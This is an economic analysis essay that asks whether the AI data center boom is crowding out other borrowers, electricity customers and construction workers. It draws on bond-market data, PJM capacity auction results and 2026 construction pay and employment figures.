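
Treasury yields have risen. The 30-year yield reached 5.31% in August, its highest since 2007, and the 10-year yield, which strongly influences mortgage rates, reached 5% in mid-September, according to *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a CFR podcast on which Slok was a guest. Higher Treasury yields make borrowing more expensive for nearly everyone, including companies that have nothing to do with AI.

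But investors show little sign of turning away from other companies. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* describes corporate spreads as extremely tight even as companies issued record amounts of investment-grade bonds. The bond investor PIMCO found in the spring that 30-year bonds from companies other than hyperscalers were unusually scarce, and *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* (2026) treats this scarcity as helping the wider market. But the bonds may be scarce partly because high yields discouraged some companies from issuing such long-term debt.

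Investors have become more cautious about AI companies in particular. When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in the summer, orders peaked at $62 billion but fell to almost $41 billion after it offered investors a smaller spread, according to GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading*. In October, the annual cost of insuring Meta's debt against default reached a record of about $1.15 per $100, Ma reports. For CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, the cost was about $11.45. If lenders were short of money in general, spreads should have widened for other companies too. It looks more as if lenders feel they already own a lot of AI debt.

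Small companies rarely issue bonds, so these figures reveal little about them. There is some evidence from business development companies, funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms. *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports that spreads on these funds' loans had recently narrowed. That suggests data centers were not making credit scarcer for these borrowers. But most of the autumn's rise in interest rates came later, and a loan with a small spread can still be too expensive when the underlying rate is high. Many of the smallest firms borrow from banks at rates that follow the Fed's policy rate, so AI affects their borrowing costs mainly if it leads the Fed to keep that rate high.

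On the CFR podcast, Slok said that AI now receives 87% of venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies, and that much of it used to go to drug and biotechnology companies. This looks like a clearer case of crowding out, but AI's share can rise without other companies raising less. If AI startups went from raising $50 billion to $335 billion while all other startups continued to raise $50 billion, AI's share would rise from 50% to 87%. Showing crowding out would require evidence that the other startups raised less than they would have without AI.

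### AI, deficits and inflation

Most of the extra cost to other borrowers has therefore come through Treasury yields, and AI is only one possible reason for their rise.

Hyperscalers' bonds affect Treasuries because the same investors buy both. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* explains that when Amazon or Alphabet sells $5–6 billion of 30-year bonds, it competes with the government for money from pension funds and insurers. Other buyers often hedge against interest-rate changes by selling Treasuries, which pushes Treasury yields up further. Ma (2026), in *AI hyperscalers are 'reverse crowding' the Treasury*, calls this the reverse of the usual worry that the government crowds out companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was concerned enough in August to suggest that AI companies issue fewer long-term bonds.

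The most direct measurement comes from Leilei Lu and Fan Xia, economists at AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies. They compared days when five hyperscalers announced new bonds with other days between January 2023 and October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026), the 10-year Treasury yield rose by about 3.8 basis points (0.038 percentage points) more on announcement days, a statistically significant difference.

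Lu and Xia also split the yield into parts and found that most of the rise was in real yields, which exclude compensation for expected inflation. The term premium, the extra return that investors want for tying up their money for years, rose by about 2.5 basis points. Expected inflation and expected Fed policy hardly changed. These results are consistent with investors wanting a higher return for absorbing so many long-term bonds, or with the announcements convincing them that the AI boom would need more investment.

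The effect is small, and the sample covers only 14 bond issues. If all 14 effects had lasted, they would have added about half a percentage point to the 10-year yield over almost four years. Lu and Xia cite BIS research suggesting that such effects fade quickly, which would make the total smaller. But investors often expect large deals in advance, so some of the effect may come before the announcement.

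This method also can't capture the slower process that concerns Slok, in which AI spending strengthens the economy and the Fed keeps rates higher as a result. Investors learn little about that process from one more Amazon bond. The direct effect of the bonds seems too small to account for most of the rise in rates, so Krugman's claim that AI is the main cause of high rates depends heavily on this slower process.

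The federal deficit is almost $2 trillion a year, over six times the hyperscalers' expected bond issuance. The gap is smaller for long-term debt. In the first three quarters of 2026, the five companies in the AMRO study issued about $160 billion of dollar debt, compared with $800 billion of 10-, 20- and 30-year Treasuries. Most bond investors blame the deficit for high long-term yields, according to Roytburg. Sebastian Mallaby, one of the CFR podcast's hosts, argued that government borrowing was crowding out AI.

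These views are compatible, because two large borrowers competing for the same savings raise borrowing costs for each other and for home buyers. But deficits were already large before 2026, so they better explain why yields were already high than why they rose so quickly that year.

Inflation and the war with Iran explain the timing of the rise in yields better than AI borrowing does. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes a sharp fall in bond prices in May partly to AI borrowing and partly to inflation fears and changing expectations of the Fed. PIMCO attributes most of the rise in yields to the war and to investors' growing belief that the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, was willing to raise rates. Warsh said in September that "the competition for capital is real." He attributed the rise to a stronger economy, the war and the hyperscalers'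 borrowing, but did not mention the deficit.

This evidence best fits TwentyFour Asset Management's judgment that hyperscalers are adding to the pressure on long-term yields but are not its source. Their influence may weaken. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* argues that as spreads on hyperscalers' bonds widen, the bonds compete less directly with Treasuries, and the companies may find it harder to issue more.

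### Could foreign savers fill the gap?

The United States can borrow from abroad, so Americans' saving does not limit US investment. If foreign savers supplied enough money at the existing interest rate, AI companies could borrow as much as they liked without crowding out other borrowers. Krugman thinks something close to this happened in the 1990s.

Some foreign money is reaching the hyperscalers. Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026) counts about $170 billion of hyperscaler bonds issued by June 26, more than a third of them in currencies other than the dollar. By the end of May, Alphabet was the seventh-largest borrower in a major index of euro bonds from non-financial companies and the fourth-largest in the equivalent sterling index, according to Bahceli's *AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets*.

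Selling bonds abroad does not necessarily bring more money into the US. A German insurer might sell US Treasuries to buy Alphabet's euro bonds, which would only shift its lending from the US government to Alphabet. The foreign bond sales are therefore consistent with Krugman's observation that total foreign investment has not surged. BNY takes the sales as a sign that hyperscalers are saturating their market.

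Yields also rose, which would not have happened if foreigners had been willing to lend unlimited amounts at the old rate. Foreign lending has probably reduced the competition for capital without eliminating it. Because the United States borrows so much, its demand for capital can also raise interest rates elsewhere. Lu and Xia studied hyperscalers' bonds because Treasury yields influence borrowing costs across East Asia, so some of the borrowers that AI crowds out may be companies in Indonesia or the Philippines.

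## Is the AI buildout making electricity scarcer for other users?

A data center in Virginia can borrow from savers in Germany, but its electricity has to come from plants on the same grid, and new plants can take years to build. If data centers need more than those plants can spare, other customers have to pay more or put up with a less reliable supply. Electricity is one of the two resources that Slok emphasized in October. For electricity, there is a fairly direct estimate of what data centers add to costs, though it covers only part of the country.

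### How much electricity do data centers use?

US data centers used about 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, 4.7% of the national total, according to Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They multiplied the number of servers in use by the power each one draws, then added storage, networking and cooling. The total excludes cryptocurrency mining but includes a lot of computing unrelated to AI.

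Other estimates vary widely. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* reports the 7% figure from the International Energy Agency (IEA), along with an estimate that data centers caused about half of the growth in US demand in 2025. The US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) also gives a figure of 7%, but as the share of the commercial sector's electricity that servers alone used in 2025. That sector uses about 1,500 TWh a year, so servers would have used roughly 105 TWh, or 2.5% of all US electricity, excluding their cooling.

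Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the US total, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. Much of the uncertainty is about how heavily AI servers will be used. If the servers that answer users' requests are used more, and draw more power while idle, than expected, total data center electricity use would be about 20% higher.

In their main forecast, data centers account for 33% of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. The rest comes from other users, whose use would rise by 24%, so the forecast does not show data centers taking electricity away from other users overall.

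The EIA's October forecast also shows electricity demand growing moderately. Total use is forecast to rise by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Use by the commercial sector, which includes data centers, is forecast to rise by 3.7% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027.

The growth is geographically concentrated, which national averages don't show. Annual commercial electricity sales in Virginia rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, largely because of data centers. Only Texas, a much larger state, had comparable growth, according to EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026).

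### How data centers affect other customers' bills

In much of the country, utilities buy electricity in a wholesale market. The grid operator accepts offers from power plants, starting with the cheapest, until supply meets demand. Every plant is then paid the price of the most expensive offer accepted. When data centers use more electricity, the operator has to turn to more expensive plants, and other customers pay the higher price too.

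Some grid operators also hold capacity auctions, in which they pay plant owners to promise that their plants will be available when demand is highest. Owners receive these payments on top of what they earn from selling electricity. Operators decide how much capacity to buy by forecasting demand, often years ahead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region needs 90 power plants, and that 90 owners will each accept $10 million a year to keep theirs available. The region pays $900 million. Data centers then raise the need to 100 plants, and the owners of the ten extra plants want $30 million each. Every plant gets the same price, so the total rises to $3 billion. The original customers pay $2.7 billion of that, three times as much as before, although they use no more electricity.

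Bills also cover the cost of the grid, including power lines and substations. A large new customer can raise or lower this part of other people's bills. Suppose a utility's grid costs $1 billion a year and its customers use 10 TWh, so each pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. A data center then adds 2 TWh. If the utility needs to spend another $100 million a year to serve it, the charge falls to about 9.2 cents for everyone, because the cost of the existing grid is spread over more electricity. If it needs to spend another $400 million a year, the charge rises to about 11.7 cents.

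The outcome therefore depends on how much new equipment a data center needs and how much of that equipment it pays for. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission began investigating whether regional grids were dividing the cost of upgrades fairly, according to *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026).

Canary Media reports that data centers are not yet directly raising electricity costs in most regions, and names one exception, the territory of PJM Interconnection. Bills have risen in much of the country for other reasons, including volatile natural gas prices and the cost of repairing and expanding grids.

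### What happened in PJM's auctions

PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or parts of 13 states, including Virginia. It used to buy capacity cheaply, but the price rose more than ninefold in a single auction and has stayed high since.

The table shows the price of one megawatt (MW) of capacity for one day, from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. It also shows how much data center demand PJM included in its forecast for each auction, from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for problems.

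| Year of supply | Price per MW per day | Data center demand in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21,470 MW |

A temporary cap that PJM agreed to with state governors and federal regulators held down the last three auction prices. The market monitor estimated that the cap saved $9.9 billion in the 2027/28 auction alone, according to Utility Dive.

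Data centers caused most of the recent growth in expected demand. PJM's forecast of peak demand for 2027/28 was about 5,250 MW higher than its forecast for 2026/27, and PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 MW of the increase to data centers.

Monitoring Analytics estimated how much data centers added to the cost of capacity. In the latest auction, held in July 2026, they added $6.3 billion, or 38% of the $16.4 billion total. Over the last four auctions, they added $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total.

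Data centers pay part of the $6.3 billion, because they pay for capacity too. But even if every data center in the latest forecast were running and paid the full price, together they would pay only about $2.5 billion a year, leaving roughly $3.8 billion for other customers. Some of those customers will avoid their share because they own power plants or have already agreed on a price with a supplier. For the same reason, PJM (2026) cautions that the $16.4 billion total is not what customers will pay.

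At the 2024/25 price, the capacity that PJM bought in July would have cost about $1.5 billion, almost $15 billion less than it did. By the monitor's figures, data centers account for less than half of the difference, and without them capacity would still have cost about $10 billion in the latest auction, up from an average of about $8 billion in the three before it. One reason for the rise is that PJM is losing coal plants, which supplied 2,941 MW less in the latest auction than in the previous one, mainly because they had closed or switched to gas.

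When supply is this tight, any large group of customers has a big effect on the price. Removing the same amount of demand from homes or factories would also have made capacity much cheaper. The main reason to blame data centers in particular is that their demand is new.

Some of that demand may never appear. Local opposition has led to the cancellation of some major projects, according to Utility Dive. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told the publication that customers were paying for potential data centers as well as existing ones. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast* (Howland, 2026) reports that by November, Monitoring Analytics and state ratepayer advocates wanted PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

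### From the auction to the bill

Capacity is only part of the wholesale cost of electricity, and the wholesale cost is only part of a customer's bill. In the first half of 2026, wholesale electricity in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics calculated that it would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity prices.

The difference of $11.11 per megawatt-hour is about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If utilities passed on the whole amount, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month, and a factory that uses 50,000 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $555,000 more a year. A factory that competes with others outside PJM's territory can't easily raise its prices to cover this, like the manufacturers in Corden and Neary's model.

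Electricity itself, rather than capacity, accounted for about 61% of the increase in wholesale costs, and much of that came from a winter price spike. Electricity cost $155 per megawatt-hour in January, $82 in February and $40 in March. January alone made up about 42% of the cost of electricity over the six months.

Data centers use electricity fairly steadily, so they are unlikely to have caused a one-month spike by themselves. They may have made it worse by leaving PJM with less spare supply. The monitor's estimate excludes any effect of data centers on the price of electricity or on transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026), so the total effect of data centers is probably larger than $11.11.

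Electricity bills rise by a much smaller percentage than capacity auction prices. PJM expected the 2026/27 auction to add 1.5% to 5% to some customers' bills, according to Energy Central's *PJM's latest capacity auction*.

### Why isn't there more supply?

Only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW of capacity that PJM bought in July came from new or upgraded power plants, even though a high price should encourage companies to build them. Over the same period, PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by about 2,000 MW.

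The auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of what it needs to meet its reliability standard, which allows for one shortage every ten years. The previous auction also fell short, by about 6,500 MW, but before that the region as a whole had never missed its target. PJM does not think the shortfall will necessarily cause blackouts, but it will have less spare capacity if plants fail or demand is unexpectedly high. The price cap limits how much more customers pay for scarce capacity, but they still face a greater risk of an outage.

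PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the earlier shortfall to surging data center demand and global supply chain problems. Slow approvals explain only some of the delay, because in July 2025 developers had yet to build more than 46,000 MW of projects that PJM had already approved. PJM (2025) cited permitting, supply chains and changing project economics as reasons.

The New Jersey report adds that investors are wary because they don't know how many data centers will appear or how PJM will change its market rules. A gas plant can run for decades, so a company that built one to serve data centers could lose a lot of money if the AI boom ended early.

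Gas turbines have become much more expensive. *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports the IEA's finding that US investment in gas power tripled in 2025, partly because of data centers and partly because of "soaring" turbine prices. Because turbines cost more, new capacity will have grown less than spending. A utility that needs a turbine to replace an old coal plant also pays the higher price, even if it serves no data centers.

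Connecting to the grid is another bottleneck. Some US utilities have told data center developers that they will have to wait years for a connection, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. Part of the problem is that data centers are thought to use, on average, only about half of the connection capacity they ask for, because they want backup and need to carry out maintenance. On that assumption, Smith and colleagues calculated that data centers would need 148 gigawatts (GW) of connections by 2030, with about 17 GW added every year. A utility may therefore have to delay or turn away other customers while some of the capacity it has reserved for data centers sits idle.

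For the country as a whole, construction is speeding up. In February, developers planned to add 86 GW of generating capacity in 2026, which would be a record, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The 525 MW in PJM's auction is much smaller because of where and what companies are building. Much of the new capacity is outside PJM's territory, and Apricitas' *America's Electricity Gap* attributes the growth in investment entirely to wind, solar and other alternative sources. In its auction, PJM counts only the capacity it expects to be available when the grid is under most strain, which for solar is much less than the maximum. In the first half of 2026, PJM's solar farms generated on average only 21% of their maximum output.

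### The comparison with China

China has been adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. In 2024 it added 429 GW, compared with 51 GW in the United States, according to the newsletter article *AI's bottleneck is power*. China generates more than twice as much electricity, but even relative to generation, it added roughly four times as much capacity. If American developers complete all 86 GW planned for 2026, they will add only a fifth of what China added in 2024.

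Energy Connects quotes a remark that connecting a new data center to the grid is "a non-issue in China". This suggests that the shortage in the United States is due more to how slowly the country builds power plants and grids than to AI's demand for electricity. Data centers would compete much less with other users in a country that could expand its supply quickly.

OpenAI cited the need to compete with China when it urged the White House to aim for 100 GW of new electricity capacity a year. Building that much would benefit OpenAI whether or not it was the right amount for the country.

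### Are factories and homes going without power?

Bills can rise without a shortage that stops other businesses from growing, and there is little direct evidence that a lack of electricity has delayed, moved or priced out particular factories or housing projects. The long waits for grid connections mostly involve data centers. A factory or large housing development that applies to the same utility could face the same wait, and paying more might not help if the utility handles requests in the order they arrive. This is an inference from the shortage rather than a measured effect.

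National figures show little sign so far that the AI buildout is making electricity scarcer for other users. Industrial electricity use grew by 0.7% in 2025, and the EIA expects it to grow by 1.2% in 2026 and 2.7% in 2027. If data centers were crowding out factories on a large scale, that growth would probably be slowing.

Household use is harder to interpret. According to Facilities Dive, the EIA's May forecast expected it to grow by only about 0.5% a year in 2026 and 2027, even as prices continued to rise. Growth could be slow because high prices are making people cut back, because builders are completing few homes, or because appliances are becoming more efficient.

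The industrial forecast does not rule out losses in particular places. A manufacturer that gives up on expanding in Virginia might build in a state with more spare power, leaving the national total unchanged. Some of the industrial growth may also come from factories that make equipment for data centers. The strongest evidence for Slok's claim about electricity is therefore that data centers have made power more expensive and less secure in PJM's territory, not that they have left other industries without power.

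## Is the AI buildout drawing workers away from other employers?

Workers are the third resource in Slok's argument. If data centers are drawing them away from other employers, pay in the building trades should be rising faster than pay elsewhere, and other projects should be running late or costing more. National pay figures for 2026 fit the claim, but the clearest evidence of delays is local.

### Who builds data centers, and who runs them?

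Building data centers requires unusually many electricians. Electrical work makes up about half of the construction work, according to Construction Executive, and 45% to 70% of the construction budget, according to the main electricians' union.

A fairly small part of the construction industry can cause a shortage of workers in one trade if it relies heavily on that trade. Oxford Economics expects data centers to make up 4.5% of US construction in 2030. Suppose half of that is electrical work, compared with 10% (an invented figure) of all other construction. Data centers would then account for about 19% of the country's electrical construction work.

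Data centers need far fewer workers once they open than during construction. In December 2025, Meta's *One Year In* counted 3,700 construction workers so far at its Hyperion site in Louisiana. Meta has since expanded the project to more than $50 billion. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* lists 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones, or more than $50 million of investment per permanent job. Meta expects to reach 1,000 permanent jobs by 2036, according to KPEL, a local radio station. The surrounding parish has 20,000 residents, so many of the builders have to come from elsewhere.

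Each site therefore competes for workers mostly during construction. But if its electricians go straight to another data center, their old employers may not get them back for years.

Other workers make the turbines, generators and cooling systems. Early in 2026, orders at GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and grid equipment, were 71% higher than a year earlier, and Caterpillar's power generation sales were up 48%, according to the Taipei Times (2026). US manufacturers added 117,000 jobs between December 2025 and November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The Bureau does not estimate how many of these jobs are due to AI. A furniture factory may well have lost machinists to a turbine factory, but there is no sign in the total that AI is drawing workers away from manufacturing as a whole.

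AI engineers matter less for Slok's claim because they develop AI models and software rather than build data centers, and home builders employ few of them. Carmakers do compete with AI companies for programmers, but they would still do so if all the data centers were built abroad.

### Pay and jobs in the building trades

The table shows how jobs and pay changed over a year in each part of the construction industry. Associated General Contractors (2026), a trade association of construction firms, compiled the figures from government data. The pay figures leave out supervisors.

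| | Jobs, year to August 2026 | Hourly pay, year to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Home building | +0.1% | +1.3% |
| Other building | +2.8% | +5.3% |
| Heavy and civil engineering | +2.3% | +4.5% |
| Specialty trades | +1.3% | +6.0% |
| Whole economy (pay: private sector) | +0.4% | +3.3% |

Specialty trade contractors do one kind of work, such as wiring, plumbing or roofing. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they employed 5.27 million people in July 2026, and their workforce included about 565,000 electricians in 2025. Contractors working on homes cut 20,700 jobs over the year to August, while those working on other buildings added 86,000.

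Pay in the specialty trades rose 2.7 percentage points faster than in the private sector as a whole, compared with less than one point faster a year earlier. The increase in this gap is the best national evidence that competition for these workers has increased.

Jobs have shifted slightly from work on homes to work on other buildings, which probably pays more. That would raise average pay even if nobody got a raise. But if work on other buildings paid 20% more, the shift would account for only about 0.2 percentage points of the 6% increase. The average also includes roofers and painters, so electricians' pay may have risen faster.

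FRED's *Average Hourly Earnings of All Employees, Construction* (2026), a broader measure that includes supervisors, shows construction pay growing by 4.4% in the year to May and 4.2% in the year to September. That is faster than the 3% for all private employees in the year to November, but it isn't speeding up.

Vacancies also don't suggest a severe national shortage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 238,000 open construction jobs in January 2026, less than 3% of the industry's employment, though winter is a slow season for builders. Contractor magazine's *Power, Tariffs and Labor are Reshaping the Nonresidential Construction Market* estimates that the industry needs 349,000 additional workers in 2026, but that figure isn't a count of open jobs.

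### Are data centers poaching workers?

Data centers are drawing workers away from other employers in Abilene, Texas. Scotty Wristen, who owns an electrical company there, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that he had lost five workers to data centers, including some who had been with him for five or eight years. He can afford to pay $20 an hour, while the data centers pay $35 plus overtime and living expenses. Gene Lantrip, a local home builder, said his electrical subcontractor had lost two lead electricians and several helpers, and that houses now took two months longer to build.

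The data center is Stargate, a project of OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe. Construction Owners reports a construction workforce of about 6,000 and an expected permanent staff of about 300.

The pay gap is usually smaller outside Abilene. Data center construction jobs pay up to 30% more than typical construction jobs, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank. Some of that premium probably reflects longer hours and more specialized skills, so a worker who switched might gain less than 30% for the same work.

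Oilfield services companies, like home builders, are losing skilled workers, and contacts in the Dallas Fed's district said the workers were leaving for power and AI projects. Axios (2026) reported this in July from the Beige Book, the Fed's regular collection of comments from businesses. In the Philadelphia district, a shortage of electricians had delayed data centers themselves, so high pay does not always attract enough workers to build them.

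The largest recent survey of contractors is Associated General Contractors' *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), with 1,830 responses from July and August. Of the firms trying to hire electricians, 81% were having difficulty, the highest share for any trade. In the same survey, 58% of firms blamed data centers for more competition for skilled workers, 49% for pressure on wages and 30% for higher turnover.

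The association describes those last three percentages in one place as shares of the firms that reported on data centers' effects, and in another as shares of contractors that do data center work, who were 28% of respondents. Either way, the finding that 58% face more competition because of data centers doesn't apply to all contractors. The association also lobbies for training funds and work visas, so it has a reason to emphasize shortages.

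Its figures on delays are less favorable to the claim that data centers are poaching workers. Some 42% of firms said a lack of workers had delayed projects, down from 45% a year earlier. That share should have risen if data centers were making labor scarcer for builders across the country.

### Where are workers scarce?

Construction costs in major data center markets are rising about twice as fast as the national average, according to *US Data Centre Boom Raises Costs Across Construction Markets* (Iacobacci, 2026). The forecasting firm Oxford Economics, where Iacobacci works, found that building costs rose by more than 7% over a year in Dallas, Baltimore and Pittsburgh, compared with 3.9% nationally. Iacobacci attributes the faster increases to competition for skilled workers and materials, and reports delays to some other kinds of projects.

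But rising costs don't always mean a local boom is using up workers. In Pittsburgh, construction employment fell by 6% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Associated General Contractors' *Fewer Than Half Of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs* (2026). Something else must have pushed up costs there, perhaps materials or demand from projects elsewhere in the region.

Ohio fits the claim better. Construction employment grew by 14% over the same period in Columbus, whose suburb New Albany has a large cluster of data centers. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that data centers are raising wages in the skilled trades and costs for homes and other businesses.

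There is less evidence for Northern Virginia, long the country's main data center hub. Iacobacci names it as one of the places where construction is most concentrated, but the published cost figures are for other cities. The neighboring Washington, D.C.–Maryland area added 5,800 construction jobs in 2025, a 12% increase and the most of any metro area, according to Construction Citizen's *AGC's Data DIGest* (2026). That would be consistent with a regional shortage, but job growth alone doesn't show that other employers lost workers.

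In June, Georgia overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest place for data center construction (Hansen, *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms*, 2026). Yet Atlanta lost 3,700 construction jobs in the year to July, and by the autumn it had lost more than any other metro area (Associated General Contractors, *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs*, 2026). Other kinds of construction there seem to have shed more workers than data center construction added.

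Research on earlier data centers suggests that they usually add to local employment. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) reviews studies by Yue and Zeng and by Alvarez and colleagues, which found that private employment rose 3.5% to 5% over five to six years in counties that got their first large data center, with larger gains in construction. But some of the added workers may have come from neighboring counties, as with Allcott and Keniston's oil counties. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that estimated gains are typically smaller when the method accounts for such displacement.

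### Immigration and retirement

Builders had trouble hiring before the latest surge in data center construction. Fortune (2026) reports that 92% of construction firms that were hiring in 2025 said it was hard to find qualified workers. It blames President Trump's immigration crackdown for worsening an existing shortage. Immigrants make up 35% of construction workers, according to Glass Magazine.

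In the summer survey, about 29% of contractors reported some effect from immigration enforcement in the previous six months. Sixteen percent said their subcontractors had lost workers, and 12% said workers had left or not shown up because of actual or rumored enforcement. These losses are substantial, but they don't explain why pay has risen so unevenly. If a shortage of immigrants were the main cause, home builders should have had to raise pay sharply too, but their workers' pay rose by only 1.3%. Weak demand for houses may have hidden some of the effect, though, and one year's figure for such a small group is unreliable, since the same measure had risen by about 8% the year before.

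Retirement is a better explanation for electricians, but it is too gradual to explain why the gap in pay growth between the specialty trades and other work widened so much in a year. Roughly 20,000 electricians leave the workforce each year, and one in three is between 50 and 70, The Texas Tribune reports. Electricians were also retiring in 2025, when pay in the specialty trades was growing only slightly faster than elsewhere.

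The limited supply of electricians makes the effect of data centers larger. Becoming a licensed electrician takes years of apprenticeship, so when demand jumps, employers mostly have to compete for existing electricians. Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there, which helps Texas but leaves those states with fewer. Meta offers a paid five-week course with a guaranteed job at one of its sites, according to the Louisiana Radio Network. The course brings new people into construction, but five weeks is not enough to train a replacement for an experienced electrician.

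### Poached or re-employed?

Because home, office and factory construction is weak, many data center workers could have been hired after their previous projects ended rather than drawn away from other employers. Ken Simonson, the chief economist of Associated General Contractors, said "demand for workers is currently very unbalanced" because builders of data centers, power projects and advanced factories can't find enough skilled workers while firms in most metro areas are stagnating or cutting jobs. Iacobacci also thinks the soft housing market has eased the shortage somewhat.

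Nationally, construction other than housing added about 139,000 jobs over the year to August 2026. Housing construction lost about 20,000, and the number of unemployed construction workers fell by 38,000. Even if all of those people had moved into the growing part of the industry, they would have filled only about 42% of the new jobs. By this rough estimate, the rest must have gone to people who had not been working in construction, including workers from other industries and new trainees.

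Some of those people may have left employers who wanted to keep them, like the oilfield workers in Texas. The calculation also leaves out anyone who moved from a factory site to a data center, because both count as nonresidential construction. And an unemployed carpenter can't immediately do an electrician's job, so a city can have unemployed workers and a shortage of electricians at the same time.

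Unemployment among construction workers was 3.6% in October, lower than the 4.1% for all workers, according to Contractor magazine's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). Fewer construction workers are therefore idle than one might expect given the weakness in housing.

The reasons contractors gave for losing projects lend more support to the re-employment explanation. In the summer survey, 55% had seen at least one project other than a data center canceled, postponed or scaled back in the previous six months. The most common reason was rising costs, at 34%, which may include higher wages for electricians. But 27% cited financing that was too expensive or unavailable, and only 13% cited long or uncertain completion times, which a shortage of workers should affect most directly. When a developer cancels an apartment building because the loan costs too much, its electricians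 need other work, and a data center may provide it. AI could still have contributed to the cancellation if it helped raise the interest rate on that loan.

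## Which sectors have shrunk, and how much of that is due to AI?

Most other kinds of investment have weakened since the AI buildout took off. Furman calculated that private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen from 16.8% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The remaining investment includes homes, factories, offices and most machinery. The drop of 0.7 percentage points equals about $230 billion a year.

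These industries still receive more dollars than in 2023–24, because GDP has grown, but much of the increase is inflation. The category also includes software, which many economists count as part of the AI boom. Investment in buildings and ordinary machinery has therefore probably been weaker than the total suggests.

Private fixed investment outside information technology was already shrinking slightly in each of the first three quarters of 2025, with declines in both housing and business construction. Total private fixed investment grew at annual rates of 7.1%, 4.4% and 1% in those quarters, but information technology contributed 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points, more than the total in each quarter, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026).

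*Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reports that companies were building data centers at an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, 93.9% more than a year earlier. Yet total construction spending, including public projects, was 2.7% lower in September than a year earlier, according to the Census Bureau, a fall of about $60 billion. Since data center construction had risen by roughly $50 billion, spending on all other construction must have fallen by more than $100 billion.

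The increase in data center construction would explain less than half of the fall even if every extra dollar had displaced a dollar of other construction. But this comparison leaves out the equipment inside the buildings, on which companies spend far more. Financing that equipment may also have discouraged other construction by raising interest rates.

Some of these industries would have shrunk without AI, and others might have grown. Corden and Neary count a sector as declining if it is smaller than it would have been without the boom, so applying their definition requires an estimate of how large each industry would have been without AI.

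### Housing

Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while spending on information-processing equipment rose 37.4%, according to *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026). David Kelly, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, expects builders to start 1.32 million homes in 2026, the fewest since 2019. An index of visits to builders by potential buyers fell to 18 in early October, its lowest in almost 15 years. A reading below 50 means more builders describe this traffic as low than as high.

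High mortgage rates are an obvious reason, though rates like these have not always kept buyers away. The average 30-year rate was 7.32% in late October, and Kelly pointed out that it has averaged 7.68% over the past 50 years.

High home prices make similar mortgage rates much harder to afford. A family earning $100,000 a year pays about $2,130 a month if it borrows three times its income at 7.68%, but about $3,430 if high prices force it to borrow five times its income at 7.32%. Many such families still couldn't buy a home if mortgage rates fell back to where they were before the AI boom raised them.

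A shortage of workers seems to matter less nationally. Home builders raised their workers' pay by only 1.3% in the year to July, so most were not bidding hard against data centers to keep them. Builders in Abilene, who lost electricians to Stargate, are an exception.

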